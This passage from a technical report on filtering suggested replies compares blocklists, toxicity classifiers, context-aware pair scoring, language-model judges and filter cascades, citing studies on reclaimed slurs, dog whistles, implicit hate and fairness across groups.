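Blocklists include some identity terms because abusers use them. "Blacks" can introduce a racist generalisation or a census figure, and a list containing the word blocks both. Classifiers can also learn to associate identity terms with abuse from their training examples. Davidson and colleagues describe earlier research in which Google's Perspective API, which scores how toxic a text is, gave high scores to "I am a gay man". The word "gay" was too common among the toxic examples in its training data.

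Reclaimed slurs, which are insults that members of the targeted group have adopted for themselves, are harder still. Activists reclaimed "queer" in this way in the late twentieth century. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) compares two sentences from a public test set, "We fought hard for queer rights" and "That's only natural for a queer like you." A blocklist removes both if it contains "queer" and neither if it doesn't. Four classifiers tested on this set in 2021 passed only about 18% to 40% of the harmless reclaimed uses, though they passed almost all the harmless swearing. Sabadin and colleagues also tested five systems, from a keyword list to current guardrails, in eleven languages. In 51 of the 55 combinations, the system was worse than native speakers at telling harmful sentences from harmless ones that looked similar.

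Asking the affected community to write the list would help, but it would not settle every case. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) had black, LGBTQIA+ and female annotators judge posts containing slurs against their own groups, with 100 posts per slur. Their agreement scores ranged from 0.06 to 0.21, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Only six to nine people judged each slur, and the researchers recruited them through AI research networks, so the exact scores may not hold elsewhere. But disagreement this wide suggests that no single list would satisfy everyone in a group.

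Information about the speaker could also help, but it made little difference in one study. *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE* (2026) describes a system that estimates from a tweet and its author's profile whether the author is LGBTQ+, then uses the estimate to interpret the slur. On Italian and Spanish tweets, it did about as well as a standard model without this step. A reply system that used this method would have to guess from its users' mail whether they are LGBTQ+, which is a serious intrusion for no demonstrated gain.

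### When spare replies are not enough

Developers of retrieval systems have a good defence against much of this criticism, because they have far more candidate replies than they need and can lose some harmless ones without running short. The defence is strongest for reclaimed slurs. Friends can use these words affectionately with each other, but software that suggests replies to millions of people has no such relationship with them, and few users would miss the suggestion.

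A blocklist with a low overall false positive rate can still remove a large share of the harmless replies on one subject. Suppose that 10,000 of a million acceptable replies concern sexual health, and a list removes half of these and 1.5% of the rest. Its overall false positive rate is about 2%, but a sexual health clinic would find the suggestions much less useful. Adding replies on other subjects, such as meetings, would not help the clinic. Frequency thresholds make the shortage worse because they have already removed replies that few people write.

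Generic replies can also steer people away from a subject. *Recourse for Reclamation* (Chien, McKee and colleagues, 2024) describes a chatbot experiment at Google DeepMind in which filtered answers were replaced with "I don't know". One participant said they got this answer so often to questions about race and LGBT rights that the conversation turned mostly to class. This is one person's remark about a generative system, but a retrieval system could have a similar effect. If someone writes "I've told my parents I'm gay" and the only suggestions are "Thanks for letting me know" and "Sounds good!", the feature is useless at best.

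The defence also doesn't apply to filters on incoming messages or on a generative system's output, which have no surplus to draw on. If a filter on incoming messages blocks "sex", an invitation that mentions a same-sex wedding gets no suggested replies.

Replacing the list with a classifier may not remove the unfairness either. Dolma's classifier flagged 7.81% of examples of harmless queer slang, and a version of HateBERT flagged 31.16%, according to *SLAyiNG* (2025).

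### Letting users adjust the filter

Chien and colleagues' experiment tested a possible remedy, in which users decide for themselves about borderline phrases. Their software checks each answer from a language model as follows:

1. It removes very common words and splits the rest into bigrams and trigrams.
2. Perspective API gives each n-gram a score from 0 to 1, which estimates the probability that it is toxic, not how severe it is.
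3. If the highest score is below 0.35, the user sees the answer. If it is 0.7 or above, the user gets the default message.
4. Between these limits, the software shows the user the suspect phrases and asks whether to display the answer. A user who looks at it can then allow the phrase in future, block it or decide later.

The company can use the upper limit to keep some phrases blocked whatever the user prefers. Below that limit, one user can allow "queer" without changing the filter for anyone else.

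Thirty Google DeepMind employees tried this version and one with a fixed limit, and the researchers analysed results from 27 of them. Participants always chose to look at the hidden answer, and they allowed the phrase in future 68.3% of the time. The filter withheld an average of 2.4 answers per conversation, compared with 4.8 in the fixed version. Usability scores rose from 58.9 to 66.8 out of 100. However, participants felt less able to change the chatbot's responses, perhaps because the extra choice had raised their expectations.

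The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of giving users a choice. The fixed version scored whole answers, while the adjustable one scored short phrases, and that difference alone could change how often the filter intervened. The participants were also volunteers from groups interested in responsible AI, and the researchers had asked them to talk about identity, so other people might be less curious about what the filter had hidden.

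Asking users about each borderline phrase in a suggested reply would take them longer than typing the reply themselves. A settings page would be more practical, and a retrieval system could keep borderline replies in a separate part of the response set for users who opt in. The settings would need protection, since the words someone allows may reveal their religion, health or sexual orientation. They also could not restore text that a blocklist had removed before training.

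## Offensive replies that contain no listed phrase

Blocklists also miss much offensive text. Kannan and colleagues knew that restricting Smart Reply's vocabulary would not prevent every offensive phrasing, so they focused on choosing which replies to allow.

The grouping began with 100 groups of common replies, such as "thanks" and "sounds good", each with three to five examples. Software compared the other frequent replies with these examples by the short phrases they shared. It added each reply to the group it matched best and left out those that matched no group well. To find new groups, it repeatedly sampled 100 of the leftover replies and tried each as the start of a group. Human raters then checked whether the leading replies in each group belonged there.

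An unusually worded insult probably matches no group of replies, so the system leaves it out even if nobody thought to ban it. But a common rude reply could form its own group, and the raters judged whether a reply fitted its group, not whether it might offend. The method also can't protect a generative system, which can write replies that belong to no group.

### Altered spellings

People disguise listed words by changing the spelling or inventing substitutes. *Stronger Together* (2025), a paper about hate speech research, calls this "algospeak" and gives the example of "unalive", which can mean "kill" or "suicide". Normalisation can undo simple spelling changes, but no spelling rule connects "unalive" with "suicide", so someone has to add the word to the list.

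Many people use words like "unalive" to discuss a painful subject on platforms that might hide a plainly worded post. A reply filter that lists "unalive" may therefore remove harmless text. The entry is more useful in a filter on incoming messages, because someone who writes about their own suicidal thoughts should not get "Sounds good!" as a reply.

Disguised spellings rarely reach a response set, because few people use any one of them and the frequency threshold removes rare replies. They are more of a problem in a generative system's training text.

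### Paraphrase and insinuation

"We got more done before you joined" is an insult, but every word in it would pass any blocklist. It is spelled correctly, so normalising the spelling would not help a filter catch it.

In *Latent Hatred*, ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues (2021) studied implicit hate speech in tweets from American hate groups. They define it as coded or indirect language that disparages people for characteristics such as race or gender. From 4.7 million tweets, they selected those with words typical of each group's ideology, then removed any that a classifier marked as offensive or that contained an entry from either of two public word lists. Crowd workers labelled about 19,000 of the remaining tweets, and judged 933 explicitly hateful and 4,909 implicitly hateful. About three in ten were therefore hateful, although none contained an entry from either list. The proportion would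 be far lower in ordinary mail, which contains much less hate.

Trained annotators sorted the implicit tweets by type. The largest group (35%) presented white people as the real victims of racism. Another 28% incited violence, for example by praising hate groups, and 25% spread stereotypes or misinformation. Some of the rest relied on irony, such as "Horrors... Disney will be forced into hiring Americans". Taken literally, this is not an insult, so a reader has to recognise the sarcasm and know who posted it to see the attack on immigrants.

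ElSherief and colleagues also counted swear words in earlier collections of hate speech. In a random sample of posts from Gab, a social network, 28.2% of the hateful posts contained one, so a list of those words would have missed more than 70% of them. A list that also included slurs would do better. In two collections assembled by searching for offensive terms, 69.8% and 73.9% of the hateful posts contained a swear word. A developer who tested a blocklist on either collection would greatly overestimate its recall.

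For *ToxiGen*, Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) had the language model GPT-3 write 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups, half of them meant to be toxic. Only 1.8% contained profanity or a slur. The labels are rough, because human raters found 30% of a test sample harmful. On that sample, two toxicity classifiers scored 0.57 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Training them on ToxiGen raised the scores to 0.96 and 0.93, but on three collections of human-written text they scored 0.54 to 0.71. They had probably learned patterns specific to GPT-3's writing as well as the signs of implicit hate.

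### Code words

A code word has an ordinary meaning for most readers and a hostile or hidden one for a few. Political writers call it a dog whistle when a speaker uses it to reach one group without alarming everyone else. *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "cosmopolitan", which means "worldly" to most people and "Jewish" to some antisemites. A speaker who is challenged can claim to have meant only the ordinary meaning.

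Mendelsohn and colleagues compiled a glossary of 340 dog whistles with more than 1,000 variants. Adding them all to a blocklist would block many harmless replies, because most of the terms, such as "bankers" and "the Federal Reserve", also have innocent meanings that may be more common than the coded ones. *Silent Signals, Loud Impact* (2024), which presents a large collection of coded examples, therefore treats detection as working out which sense of a word the writer intended. For example, "soy" is usually a food, but some people use it to call a man weak and liberal.

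Toxicity classifiers have trouble with code words too. Mendelsohn and colleagues filled 237 hateful sentence templates with ordinary group names, slurs or dog whistles. Perspective API rated the sentences with dog whistles as less toxic than the others.

The researchers also asked GPT-3 what each term in the glossary meant. It gave the hidden meaning in 8.5% of its answers to a plain question, and in 54.3% when the prompt defined "dog whistle" and hinted at a secret meaning. The model had learned many of the hidden meanings but seldom gave them without a hint. A filter has a harder task, because nobody tells it which word in a message is suspicious. GPT-3 did much better with terms from mainstream politics (56.0%) than with internet slang (29.4%).

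Later models can still miss coded language. In *ToxiFrench* (2025), GPT-4o-mini explained a post that mentioned "Swedes" as a comparison of prices. Some French internet users use the word sarcastically for people of North African or Middle Eastern descent. The paper notes that a human annotator who didn't know the code would probably have made the same mistake.

*"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026) tested several language models on coded language in Chinese customer reviews. The title translates one such expression. Gemini 2.5 Flash found the most coded reviews but raised more false alarms, Qwen2.5-7B had the highest precision, and DeepSeek-V3.2 best balanced detection and precision. The prompt defined coded language and gave examples, so the models had more help than a general-purpose filter would. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better.

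Code words are a small risk in a response set. Their hidden meaning depends on who is speaking to whom, and few readers would suspect a code word in a stock reply such as "I'll ask the bankers". The risk is greater with a generative system, because it may repeat a code word from the message it is answering.

### Terms newer than the list

A dog whistle stops working once outsiders understand it, so people who use dog whistles keep inventing new ones. Mendelsohn and colleagues traced several through speeches in the US Congress. One was "Willie Horton", the name of a black prisoner who appeared in an advert for George Bush's 1988 presidential campaign. The members of Congress who mentioned Horton that year were extremely conservative. After critics publicly called the advert racist, liberals used the name more and more in their speeches. A 1988 blocklist containing the name would soon have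 flagged mainly the advert's critics.

Software can help find new terms. *IYKYK* (2025), a study of extremist language, describes an earlier method that uses social and temporal patterns in online conversations to compile lists of a group's private vocabulary. This is practical on public forums, but engineers can't read the surrounding messages in private mail to check what a new word means, so they would have to import terms found elsewhere.

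No new word can enter a fixed response set until the developer rebuilds it, but a reply already in the set can acquire a second, offensive meaning. The developer should therefore search the existing replies again whenever the blocklist changes. A generative system's output filter is just as easy to update, but the model's training data ends at a certain date, so the model may not recognise a newer insult in a user's message.

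### "I love you" at the office

A reply can also be harmless in itself but wrong for the message. When Google employees tested Smart Reply at work, it often suggested "I love you," according to the company's product announcement, *Introducing Smart Reply in Inbox by Gmail* (Miklós, 2015). Ajit Varma, a director of product management at Google, said, "You don't want to respond that to your boss," Business Insider reported.

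No blocklist or scrubber would remove "I love you", and a frequency threshold would keep it because so many people write it. The fix that Google Research described was to adjust each score for how common the reply is in general. In its simplest form, the adjusted score for a reply *r* to a message *o* is

$$\text{score}(r, o) = \frac{P(r \mid o)}{P(r)}$$

Suppose the model gives "I love you" a probability of 2% as a reply to a meeting request and "Sure, I'll be there" a probability of 1%. If "I love you" makes up 2% of all replies and "Sure, I'll be there" makes up 0.1%, dividing each probability by the reply's overall frequency gives scores of 1 and 10, so the sensible reply ranks higher.

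This makes replies more relevant, but it doesn't test whether they are appropriate. If a client writes "You're wonderful, you saved the launch!", "I love you" may be much more likely than usual and so score highly. Blocking the phrase would prevent that, but it would also stop the system from suggesting it to couples and parents. Google evidently didn't consider the phrase taboo, because Kannan and colleagues used "I love you" as one of the example groups from which they built the response set.

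### Microsoft's study of bad suggestions

In *I Can't Reply with That*, Robertson, Olteanu and colleagues (2021) studied such mismatches at Microsoft. They first interviewed 15 employees of a large technology company. One worried that the system might suggest "that's great news" as a reply to news of a death. Others complained about curt refusals, replies too familiar for work, and replies that assumed someone's gender.

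The researchers then wrote 132 pairs of messages and replies in seven categories. The table gives an example of each.

| Problem | Message | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong emotion | The sender is in good health, according to a doctor | "That's too bad." |
| Impolite | The sender will be nearby and asks if the recipient will be around | "No." |
| Confusing | The sender attaches some documents | "You are very special." |
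| Unprofessional | The sender asks for an email again | "Yup." |
| Too positive | The sender promises some attachments | "You are fantastic!" |
| Assumes gender | The sender is going to see a doctor | "Let me know what he says." |
| Culture-specific | The sender suggests a coffee | "I am down for that." |

Each pair appeared in 12 versions, one with and one without a greeting and sign-off for each of six senders, such as a supervisor or a parent. Six people judged each version, for a total of 9,504 ratings from 259 judges.

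The judges found replies with the wrong emotion the least appropriate, worse even than impolite ones. The sender's identity mattered less. Judges would have sent 35.6% of the replies unchanged to a supervisor and 39.6% to a parent.

Of the replies, 54.5% came unchanged from a large email provider's live suggestions, and another 29.5% needed only slight edits. Replies that a company considers fit for general use can therefore be badly wrong for a particular message. The study doesn't measure how often this happens, because the researchers deliberately chose problematic pairs. Suggested replies tend to be cheerful, which probably makes the problem more common. Robertson and colleagues cite a small study of Google's Allo messaging app in which 43.8% of suggestions were positive and under 4% were negative.

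The judges also rewrote 70% of the replies, and they were seven times as likely to add words as to remove them. They lengthened impolite replies by an average of 6.9 words, often by adding an apology. A blocklist can only detect words that are present, so it can't detect the omissions that make a bare "No." offensive.

### Agreeing with an insult

A normally friendly reply such as "I know, right?" becomes offensive when it follows a racist joke. Baheti, Sap and colleagues (2021) studied this problem in *Just Say No*, using 2,000 Reddit threads, half of which they selected because a classifier had marked the last comment as offensive. DialoGPT and GPT-3 each added a reply to every thread, and five crowd workers judged whether each comment was offensive and whether it agreed with earlier ones.

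People agreed with offensive comments 42% of the time and with inoffensive ones 13% of the time. Baheti and colleagues suspect that people who disagree with an offensive comment usually don't reply. Both models were almost twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with an inoffensive one.

If the people who answer an insult mostly share its sentiment, a system that learns which reply is most likely will learn to agree with insults. Private email may differ from Reddit, because the recipient of an insulting email is often its target and has more reason to object.

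The researchers also compared the offensive replies with a list of 378 words, phrases and patterns. The list matched 66% of those by Reddit users, 40% of GPT-3's and only 6 of DialoGPT's 179 (3.35%). DialoGPT's developers had already removed replies with listed phrases from its training text, so a similar list could catch little of what remained. Most of the 179 were direct insults in ordinary words, and a smaller number were offensive because they agreed with someone else.

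A chatbot trained to be polite can still agree with offensive comments. Facebook's Blender chatbot had extra training on polite conversations, and in 250 offensive threads, human judges found 13.6% of its replies offensive, compared with 26.0% of DialoGPT's. But Blender agreed with the offensive comment in 26.0% of threads, compared with 21.2% for DialoGPT. Blender agreed about twice as often as it was judged offensive, so the judges did not always consider agreement offensive.

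### Gender assumed from a name

The reply "I'm so happy for her!" to the message "Annie got promoted" relies on a probably correct guess about Annie's gender. Lucy, Blodgett and colleagues (2023), in *"One-Size-Fits-All"?*, put more than 240 first names into messages and sent them to three reply systems. One system used gendered pronouns and phrases such as "Congrats man!", while the other two avoided them.

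People disagree about whether reply systems should guess a person's gender. In an experiment with American judges, 39.3% of those who saw messages with names said that systems should never infer gender from them, while others preferred replies that inferred gender. In Robertson and colleagues' study, replies that assumed a gender got fairly good ratings, but judges objected to the assumption in more than 80 written explanations.

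Robertson and colleagues report that Gmail withheld suggestions containing gendered pronouns. The rule checks only the reply, and it works because a neutral reply such as "Let me know what they say" can usually replace the gendered version. A small drawback is that someone writing about her sister can't get a suggestion with "she", and some of Lucy and colleagues' judges thought "they" sounded wrong when it refers to one person.

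### Why checking the reply alone fails

Few replies have such a convenient substitute. Suppose a system suggests "That's great news!" 100,000 times, and 50 of those suggestions respond to bad news. As with the congratulations on a pregnancy, a filter that checks only the reply must make the same decision every time. It can allow the 50 bad suggestions or withhold the 99,950 good ones too. A better classifier can't avoid this choice if it also checks only the reply.

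The filter must therefore check the message as well as the reply. It can either withhold all suggestions when the message's subject is sensitive or score each reply together with the message.

### Withholding suggestions on sensitive messages

Google's ML Kit, a set of tools for app developers, offers the first remedy. It suggests replies only if the conversation has no sensitive content, according to Google's *Generate smart replies with ML Kit on Android*. Google's overview of the feature mentions a list of sensitive topics, and text+, a messaging app that uses the feature, says these include profanity and personal tragedy.

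The software needs to check each message only once, but every false alarm removes all the user's suggestions. When Lucy and colleagues tested ML Kit and Microsoft's email suggestions, they found no suggestions for some messages that contained the name Adolph, casual spellings such as "freeeezing", or most names of countries. False alarms affect some people more than others, since a man called Adolph may lose the feature whenever someone mentions him. However, some judges preferred no suggestions to bad ones.

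Messages about tragedies also don't always contain a telltale word. "Dad didn't make it" may mean that he missed dinner or that he died. One of Robertson and colleagues' interviewees noticed the same ambiguity in a suggested reply containing "he could not make it", which sounded like news of a death.

How cautious the filter should be depends on how much harm a bad suggestion can do. Kannan and colleagues thought it might be better to show suggestions slightly too often, because an unused one does little harm. That is reasonable for a pointless "Thanks!" under a newsletter, but a cheerful suggestion under news of a death can hurt the person who reads it, even if they never send it.

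### Scoring the message and reply together

A pair-scoring filter can reject "That's great news!" in reply to news of a death and still allow "I'm so sorry." Suppose that, in the example with 100,000 messages, it catches 80% of the bad pairs and wrongly rejects 1% of the good ones. It prevents 40 bad suggestions and loses about 1,000 good ones. A filter on messages with the same error rates would also prevent 40, but about 1,000 people with ordinary messages would get no suggestions. With pair scoring, a retrieval system can offer the next reply in its ranking when the filter rejects one.

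The main drawback is the computation required. A retrieval system can prepare its reply vectors in advance, but a model that reads the message and reply together can't start until the message arrives. Running it on 30,000 replies would take too long, so it is much more practical to run it on only the ten leading candidates. A generative system has to write another reply after each rejection, which keeps the user waiting.

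Pair scoring is also difficult. Baheti and colleagues trained one classifier to judge each comment by itself and another to read the whole thread. For detecting offensive replies, the first had an F1 score of 0.61 and the second 0.67. The second classifier's lead was even larger on opening comments, which have no earlier text to read, so much of the lead probably came from its training on Reddit conversations. For detecting agreement between neighbouring comments, the best F1 score was only 0.46. The crowd workers often disagreed about how to label agreement, which made the labels unreliable.

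These classifiers are from 2021, and current language models can probably judge a pair better, though they take longer to run. Withholding all suggested replies is still safer after a death, when most stock replies sound careless and the user will probably want to write something personal. Pair scoring suits messages where only some replies would be wrong, such as one in which a colleague makes a rude joke and also asks about lunch.

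## Classifiers compared and combined with blocklists

A toxicity classifier can flag an insult made of ordinary words, which a blocklist can't. But when Microsoft researchers compared the two in 2023, the blocklist let through much less harmful text and suppressed far more harmless text.

### Microsoft's text-prediction study

*Performance and Risk Trade-offs for Multi-word Text Prediction at Scale* (Vashishtha, Prasad and colleagues, 2023) tests filters on a system that suggests the next few words while someone types. Like a generative reply system, the system composes its suggestions. The paper compares an in-house blocklist with Perspective API and three publicly downloadable classifiers: HateBERT, HateXplain and TweetEval.

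They simulated a user typing test sentences one character at a time. At each point, the system works as follows:

1. A pre-filter checks the text typed so far. If it flags the text, the user gets no suggestion.
2. A small language model predicts the next words, and the software drops the prediction if the model's confidence is low.
3. A post-filter checks the typed text and the prediction together, and withholds the prediction if it flags them.
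4. If the prediction matches the next words of the test sentence, the simulated user accepts it and saves some typing.

The post-filter needs the typed text because a harmless word can complete an insult. "Mexican" is fine by itself but not after "You don't look like a".

Software generated the test sentences by filling in templates such as "All {nationality} should be {violent verb}" from word lists. Thirteen volunteers wrote many of the templates and rated their severity, and the researchers added two existing collections. The table shows each filter's leakage ratio, the share of predictions that were harmful among those that got past the filter.

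| Subject | No filter | Blocklist | HateBERT | TweetEval | HateXplain | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 0.39 | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| Nationality and region | 0.46 | 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Race | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Gender identity | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sexual orientation | 0.47 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.31 |

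The list did best on every subject. Its weakest subject was sexual orientation, presumably because the list lacked some of the relevant terms. TweetEval made the ratio for religion slightly worse because it removed some harmful predictions but a larger share of the harmless ones.

The list's advantage came with a larger reduction in the typing that predictions saved. Without a filter, accepted predictions supplied an average of 12.73% of the characters in the test sentences. Perspective reduced this to 12.29%, HateBERT to 10.67% and the list to 6.37%. These averages exaggerate the loss for ordinary users, because most of the test sentences were hostile and few people would miss help typing them. The researchers also tested 7,500 sentences from Amazon reviews, which are closer to everyday writing. For these sentences, the counts in the paper's appendix show that the list reduced the characters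 saved by 31% (the main text gives 35%), HateBERT by 2% and HateXplain by less than 1%.

Perspective preserved so many predictions because it flagged very little. Across all the test data, it flagged only 1% of the texts the list flagged. But the list missed about a third of the texts Perspective flagged, so using both would catch some text that the list alone would miss.

### Unequal treatment of nationalities

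The list was the only filter to flag "Bahai are territorial", which the volunteers considered harmful. It also flagged "All Azerbaijani should be thankful", which they considered harmless. It most likely matched the names of the groups rather than anything said about them.

Blocking the names of groups treats those groups unequally if only some of the names are on the list. Vashishtha and colleagues found that the list blocked predictions about Ukraine, Dominica and the Central African Republic but not about China, Ivory Coast or the United States. Someone writing about a holiday in Dominica would therefore have lost predictions that someone writing about China still received.

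The researchers measured this with Jain's index, which engineers also use to check whether a network shares its capacity fairly. If α<sub>*i*</sub> is the share of harmless predictions for group *i*, and there are *n* groups, then

$$J = \frac{\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i\right)^2}{n\sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i^2}$$

The index is 1 if all groups have the same share and 1/*n* if only one group gets any harmless predictions. If four nationalities each have a share of 0.4, the index is 1. If a list then blocks every prediction about two of them, the index drops to 0.8² ÷ (4 × 0.32), or 0.5.

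A high score on the index doesn't always mean good service. The blocklist made the system fairer on gender by one version of the index, which compares how often each group gets no prediction, but it did so by suppressing all text with gendered terms. Perspective improved fairness on religion more usefully. The unfiltered model had produced far more toxic predictions about Christianity and Judaism than about other religions, and Perspective reduced them to a similar level.

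A developer could avoid the problem with nationalities by leaving country names off the blocklist, or by blocking them only when they appear with hostile words, as Tice and colleagues did with "robot" and "kills".

### Why templates can't give real-world rates

The leakage ratio of 0.09 for religion comes from templated examples, about 90% of which used templates that the researchers classed as toxic or strongly sensitive. Ordinary mail contains little such text, so the ratio does not mean that 9% of a real product's suggestions about religion would be harmful. The Amazon reviews are more realistic, but nobody labelled them for harm, so the study has no leakage ratio for everyday writing. Vashishtha and colleagues give the same warning about their results.

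Templates also give some wordings a lot of weight. One of the older collections has 111 templates, which produced 334,600 examples, more than half the total. A filter that misses one of those wordings may fail thousands of times because of a single mistake.

The harm labels are uncertain too. All the volunteers were of Indian descent, and two volunteers rating the same prediction chose the same level on the four-level severity scale only 44% of the time. The study is good evidence that the list was stricter than the classifiers, but only weak evidence of how often any of them would fail in use.

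### Classifiers in 2025 and 2026

Perspective's results are now mainly of historical interest, because the service closes on 31 December 2026. Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* offers no direct help with moving to another tool.

Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, reviewed 241 papers that used or studied the service. They note, among other problems, that Google's Jigsaw unit retrained the model without publishing version numbers. When other researchers rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version, the number rated toxic fell by 49%. A developer who had tuned a threshold on the old version would have had a different filter without changing anything, whereas a blocklist changes only when someone edits it.

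Perspective's scores were also easy to misread. Jigsaw normalised them on a collection in which half the comments were toxic. Suppose that a score of 0.7 means a 70% chance of toxicity in that collection. If only 1% of a company's messages are toxic, the odds for a message with the same score are

$$\frac{0.7}{0.3} \times \frac{0.01}{0.99} \approx 0.024$$

which is a chance of about 2.3%.

The performance of alternatives to blocklists varies greatly from one test to another. In *PersonaHate*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran four detectors on four public collections of hate speech. The table shows their F1 scores as percentages.

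| Collection | Detoxify | LFTW-RoBERTa | Cardiff-RoBERTa | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateBenchSet (written by language models) | 75.4 | 79.4 | 82.7 | 85.3 |
| HateXplain (Twitter and Gab) | 63.5 | 72.4 | 71.7 | 79.9 |
| Davidson (Twitter) | 73.6 | 82.3 | 90.8 | 75.8 |
| MHS (YouTube, Twitter and Reddit) | 71.8 | 66.7 | 68.8 | 55.5 |

Llama Guard 3 came first on two collections and last on another. Detoxify came first on that one, but was the weakest detector on the rest. A developer who chose a detector from one published score could easily pick the wrong one for private mail, which resembles none of these collections.

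A small classifier can outperform a much larger one. The same researchers trained a model with 184 million parameters on 67,000 synthetic examples, and it averaged 77.5% across the four collections. Llama Guard 3, which is more than 40 times as large, averaged about 74%. A model that small requires little enough computation to run on every generated reply.

Two other audits found weaknesses that matter for generated replies. *HateBench* (2025) reports that detectors are worse at detecting hate speech from newer language models, which use a wider vocabulary. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) tested commercial moderation services and found that most minorities received higher hate scores than majority groups, though the effect was small for some groups and varied between services.

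### Language models as judges

Developers can also ask a general-purpose language model to rate a text, a method called LLM-as-a-judge. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) combined ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, with three prompts and four rating scales to make 120 judges. They tested these on 521 sentences. Fifteen people had rated each sentence's toxicity from 1 to 7.

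On average, a judge's mean rating was 0.16 points from the human mean. Perspective rated the sentences 0.82 points too low, and Detoxify rated them 1.03 points too low. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the classifiers, because their scores estimate probability, not severity, and the researchers stretched them onto the seven-point scale. The judges' ratings followed the human ones closely, even with a short prompt and no examples.

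Changing the scale alone could shift a judge's average by up to 0.93 points, mostly because judges gave inflated ratings on a scale from −3 to 3. No model was consistently best. GLM-5.3 ranked first in four of the twelve combinations of prompt and scale and ninth in two others. Averaging the ratings of three different models reduced the deviation from human ratings by 35%, so a small panel is a better choice than searching for the single best judge.

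A classifier with high overall accuracy can still miss more hate speech about one group than about others. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) tested four language models on a public test of hate speech detection. All four exceeded 95% balanced accuracy, which is the average of a model's accuracy on hateful texts and its accuracy on acceptable texts. The researchers then compared sentences that differed only in the group they named. Hy4 Preview missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about six other groups, and DeepSeek Flash 4.4 points more often. The other two models had smaller gaps or none.

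The models' explanations suggest a reason for the gap. Hy4 Preview tended to describe the hostility in "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike, but treated the same words about another group as an attack on that group. This contrast appeared in 22 of the 30 templates where it missed the version about women. Adding a definition of hate speech that names sex as a protected characteristic didn't close the gap.

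A reply system should suggest neither hate speech nor expressions of personal dislike, so the distinction between them hardly matters here. A developer should therefore ask the judge whether the recipient could find the reply offensive, not whether it is hate speech. The result is still a reason to test any judge with sentences that differ only in the group they mention, as Vashishtha and colleagues did for nationalities.

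### A cheap list before a slower model

Running a language model on hundreds of millions of messages takes too much time and compute. A cascade reduces the work by using a lightweight filter to select suspicious texts and a better model to examine only those. If the filter uses *c*<sub>1</sub> units of compute per text, the model uses *c*<sub>2</sub>, and the filter passes on a share *e* of the texts, the average compute per text is *c*<sub>1</sub> + *e* × *c*<sub>2</sub>.

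*Deep Ignorance* describes a filtering cascade in unusual detail. The cascade's design applies to reply systems, but its error rates don't, because it removes text about biological hazards rather than abuse.

The researchers had a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, extract technical terms from 15,231 papers on hazardous biology and then check each term for relevance. They kept 6,178 terms, each with at least 40% of its occurrences in hazardous papers and the rest in general biology papers. A document with two or more of these terms goes to ModernBERT, a small classifier they trained on about 198,000 labelled documents.

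On a test set made up mainly of scientific papers, the list had a recall of 98.0% and a precision of 58.3%. On a second set, which added web pages, recall was 98.2% and precision 44.0%. The second recall figure is less reassuring than it looks because the researchers took the extra web pages from documents the list had already flagged, so these pages could not reveal anything the list had missed.

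Llama labelled about 75,000 of the web pages that the blocklist flagged and, according to the counts in the paper, marked only about 11% as containing hazardous material. If those labels are right, roughly eight in nine of the ordinary web pages that the list flags are harmless.

In the last phase of training, which used more scientific text, the list flagged 9.36% of documents. ModernBERT, the second stage, cleared nearly half of these, so the cascade removed 4.96%. The researchers had set a very cautious cut-off, removing any document that scored above 0.0105. With a cut-off of 0.5, the cascade removed 2.02% of documents in this phase. In the much larger first phase, the list flagged 8.42%, and the cascade with the looser cut-off removed 0.94%. The paper's main experiments used the list alone in the first phase, so they removed the full 8.42%.

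The saving in computation follows from the paper's figures. Running ModernBERT on the flagged documents in both phases took about 7.7 × 10<sup>19</sup> arithmetic operations. Dividing each phase's cost by the share of documents flagged gives an estimate for running it on everything:

$$\frac{6.92 \times 10^{19}}{0.0842} + \frac{7.77 \times 10^{18}}{0.0936} \approx 9.0 \times 10^{20}$$

The list therefore reduced the classifier's compute by about 91%, from 2.9% of the compute used to train the language model to 0.25%. The true saving is probably smaller, because long documents are more likely to contain two listed terms and take longer to classify. Preparing the cascade, including using Llama to write and label training examples, took more than twice as much compute as running it. For a small collection, the preparation could use more compute than the list saves.

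A list works well as the first stage of a filter for virology because papers on the subject can hardly avoid its technical terms. Abuse has no such vocabulary, and most of the hateful Gab posts that ElSherief and colleagues examined contained no swear word. A cascade that began with a list of swear words would never pass those posts to its second stage. For abuse, a small classifier is often a better first stage, followed by a language model.

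### Removing what both filters flag, or what either flags

A cascade removes a text only if both filters flag it. The developer can instead remove whatever the list flags and run the classifier on the rest, so either filter alone can remove a text.

In the earlier example, 5,000 of a million candidate replies are offensive, and the broad list has 80% recall and a 2% false positive rate. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 5% of acceptable replies. It catches 90% of the offensive replies that contain a listed phrase but only 60% of the others, which are harder to recognise. The classifier's figures are also invented.

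| | List alone | Both must flag | Either may flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies the classifier reads | 0 | 23,900 | 976,100 |
| Offensive replies missed | 1,000 | 1,400 | 400 |
| Acceptable replies removed | 19,900 | 995 | 68,655 |
| Offensive replies in a random 30,000 of the remainder | 31 | 42 | 13 |

Removing only the replies that both filters flag keeps nearly all the acceptable ones but lets through more offensive ones than the list alone. For a response set, removing every reply that either filter flags is clearly better, since the developer can easily do without 68,655 replies. This means running the classifier on about 40 times as many replies, but they are short and need to be classified only once.

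### Apertus and a fixed quota

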